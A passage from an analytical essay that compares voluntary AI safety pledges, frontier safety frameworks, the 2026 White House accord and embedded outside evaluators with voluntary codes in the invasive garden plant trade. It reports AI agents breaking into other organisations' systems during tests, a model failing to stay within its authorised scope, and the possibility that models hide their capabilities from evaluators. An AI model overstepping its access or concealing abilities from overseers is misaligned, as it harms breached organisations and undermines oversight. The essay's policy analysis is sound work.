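A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its model weights. The company may still have protected them. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and a detailed account of security measures could help someone steal the weights. Some signatories hardly develop models. The overall average also includes some scores that were easy to earn. Fourteen companies scored 100% for watermarking AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they made no models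 that produce either.

The study has no scores from before 2023 and none for companies that didn't sign, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The first companies to sign scored higher than those that joined two months later (69% against 45%). In the chemical industry, by contrast, firms that polluted more were more likely to join Responsible Care.

Twenty companies made stronger promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The last promise is the closest AI equivalent of a nursery agreeing to withdraw a plant. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had published no framework.

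*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 existing frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that copied its competitors' best provision for each criterion would have scored 54%.

The criteria come from earlier work led by a member of the team, and another group might have scored the frameworks less severely. The wording of the frameworks is more telling than the percentages. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and promises worded that way are hard to break. The St. Louis nursery code has the same weakness, since its clause on withdrawing plants applies only once the trade and its critics have agreed on a list.

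### A pledge withdrawn and a release shelved

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023 and promised to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. It removed that pledge on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights, from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing protections.

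Anthropic's reason for narrowing its AI safety pledge resembles a nursery's argument that it should keep selling an invasive shrub because competitors will supply it anyway. But Anthropic also claimed that its own restraint could leave the world less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company as saying that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The nursery's argument doesn't go that far, because a nursery that stops selling barberry doesn't make other nurseries' barberry more invasive.

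That may be true, but any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can say the same. If they all accept the argument, none will stop. Williams and Freund think this collective problem is real, and add that by its own logic Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

They also give the best defence of the change. The old pledge let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors didn't match them, so it was never as firm as many readers believed. It also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They conclude that an honest, weaker policy is better than a strict one the company wouldn't follow. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider all such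 promises by AI companies worthless.

The policy did have some effect while the pledge was in force. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, though this is the company's own assessment. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

A company can also easily change its own policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July 2026. The Dutch water-plant agreement, by contrast, required every signatory's written consent for any change.

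OpenAI provided the clearest example of restraint. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a valuable product before any customer had it, which is also when withdrawing a plant achieves the most. However, it did so under intense public scrutiny, and no rule prevents it from releasing the model later.

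A developer can also run a system it has decided not to release. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Oxford ragwort similarly escaped from a botanic garden without any nursery selling it. A commitment that covered only what companies sell would not apply to systems they run only internally.

### Evaluators chosen by the companies

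On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". Each company agreed to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

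The promise of an outside evaluator goes further than the St. Louis code did. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator and negotiate how the testing is done. The Dutch water-plant traders could not choose who checked their shops, because government inspectors did it.

Earlier in September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and that METR would publish its results.

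OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than Altman's phrase suggested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation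 exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

The other dispute is over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what they publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

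*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. This right is valuable because readers can at least learn that something is missing. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators and notes that it admitted them voluntarily, but judges that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

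Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI fired three employees in October, and two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

The new evaluators are close to the informed outsiders King and Lenox had in mind, and they probably understand the systems better than most government inspectors would. But they cannot penalise anyone, and they need the company's permission to examine its systems, whereas a volunteer can usually walk into a garden centre and read the labels.

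More than 100 signatories to AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the companies, and no payment that depends on what they find. Even evaluators who met all these conditions might not change what a company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about developing models.

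### Laws that stand behind the promises

Some AI commitments now have legal backing, which the St. Louis code lacked for most of the plants it covered. The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework. The EU has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

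According to Stelling and colleagues, California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, but it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine is small for companies that may soon be worth a trillion dollars. It could also encourage developers to keep their promises vague, since they risk a fine for breaking them. The European approach reduces this problem by specifying what a framework must contain.

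General law may also apply to public promises. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI is a public nuisance and its safety promises are deceptive. The state is asking the court to make the company change its practices and give up profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

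A court may reject these allegations. If the claim about deceptive promises succeeds, breaking a voluntary commitment will be riskier, though companies may respond by promising less.

### How AI developers differ from nurseries

Six differences affect how far the plant record applies.

| | Garden plants | Advanced AI | Effect on AI codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Thousands | Six signed the 2026 accord, 20 the Seoul commitments | Favours them |
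| Firms outside the agreement | Other nurseries and online sellers | Developers of open-weight models, about four months behind | Counts against them |
| Ease of checking | Anyone can visit a shop | Evaluators need the developer's permission | Counts against them |
| Harmless substitutes | Plentiful | Scarce, though developers can restrict a model | Counts against them |
| Speed of harm | Usually years or decades | Sometimes days | Mixed |
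| Reversibility | Possible early, then costly | Possible for a hosted model, not for released weights | Depends on the route |

**Number of firms.** A small group can police itself more easily and can also benefit more from partial agreement. Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 2% chance a year of having a model stolen. By the formula used earlier for plantings, the chance that at least one of them loses a model in a year is about 18%. If five of the ten made theft impossible, it would fall to about 10%, a much larger reduction than halving the sales of a popular shrub made in the chance of an escape.

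Agents are more like the shrub, because each task an agent performs is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose agents perform ten million tasks a year, each with a one in a million chance of a serious breach. At least one breach a year is then almost certain, and halving the number of tasks would still leave the chance above 99%. Making each task a hundred times safer would reduce the chance to about 10%. For agents, the quality of each company's safeguards may therefore matter more than how many companies sign a code. This calculation assumes that breaches are independent, which they aren't, since copies of one model share the same faults.

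**Firms outside the agreement.** Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that such models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that gap holds, a company that withholds a dangerous capability delays its spread by months, unless open-weight developers withhold it too. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the attack on it after American models refused its requests, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026).

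A four-month delay can still be useful if developers spend it repairing the software that the new capability could attack. Few nurseries could expect a similar benefit from delaying the sale of a shrub.

**Ease of checking.** A botanist can identify most plants on a shelf, but no similar inspection can establish that a model is safe. Anthropic (2026) admits that it cannot say definitively whether some models have passed its thresholds, because the science of testing them is too immature. Stelling and colleagues note that a model might also hide what it can do.

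Some AI promises are much easier to check than others. If a company says it won't release the weights of a certain model, anyone can see whether it keeps that promise. Dutch traders kept their promise to stop selling seven plants but did badly at labelling others. On that evidence, a promise not to release a specified model's weights should work better than a promise to manage its risks responsibly. Most commitments AI companies have made are of the second kind.

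A gardener who can't buy butterfly bush can plant a harmless alternative with purple flowers, but an AI customer often wants the same ability that makes a system dangerous. For example, an agent that is good at finding software flaws can help repair or exploit them. Older models are adequate for many purposes, but a developer that offers only those may lose customers to a competitor.

Advisor Perspectives suggests, as a compromise, making the best models widely available for defensive work while limiting features such as unsupervised internet connections and access to passwords. As with a supposedly sterile cultivar, safety depends on whether the restriction holds. Users can remove many of a model's restrictions once its developer has released the weights.

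People can rarely trace a wild plant to a nursery, but OpenAI publicly acknowledged its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack in July, and California sued in November. A developer that expects to be identified and sued quickly has more reason to be careful, which favours AI codes. But AI may also change too quickly for a weak code to be corrected in time. The Dutch trade took three years to negotiate its agreement, and Anthropic (2026) says that studies of whether its models help with biological weapons take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish.

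A developer can shut down a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that others have copied. That makes released weights harder to remove than a pond weed, which a water board can sometimes clear if it acts early. Unlike rhododendrons, however, weights don't reproduce without people and computers, and they may become less dangerous as defences improve.

### Is the comparison worth making?

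The best case for comparing the two is that AI developers face the same free-rider problem as nurseries. If AI companies behaved as the plant trade did, they would adopt easy commitments readily, word demanding ones loosely, and resist outside checks they don't control. This broadly describes AI companies between 2023 and 2026. Nobody predicted it, though, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

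The case against the comparison is that plants and AI systems have little else in common. Unlike a plant, an AI system might have access to passwords or conceal what it is doing from an inspector. The harm from an invasive shrub is local and gradual, whereas Stelling and colleagues warn that some harms from AI could be global or irreversible. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that the differences outweigh the similarities even between AI and natural or engineered diseases, which seem much closer to AI than garden plants do. Stone and Stone's *Python Hunting* compares AI with an invasive species, the Burmese python in Florida, but it is about abandoned machines such as delivery robots, not industry codes.

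The answer also depends on which industry AI is compared with. Someone who compared AI companies with American nuclear power would be more hopeful than someone who compared them with Florida's nurseries. AI has few firms, as nuclear power did, but it doesn't yet have a comparable regulator in the United States.

The objection about biology is sound, so the plant record can't be used to estimate how likely an AI system is to escape. The objection matters less when comparing codes, because that comparison depends on how businesses behave when a promise costs them money. There, the differences between the two industries mostly make self-regulation harder for AI. The small number of AI firms is an advantage, but it doesn't restrain a developer that never signed or let outsiders see whether signatories are keeping their word.
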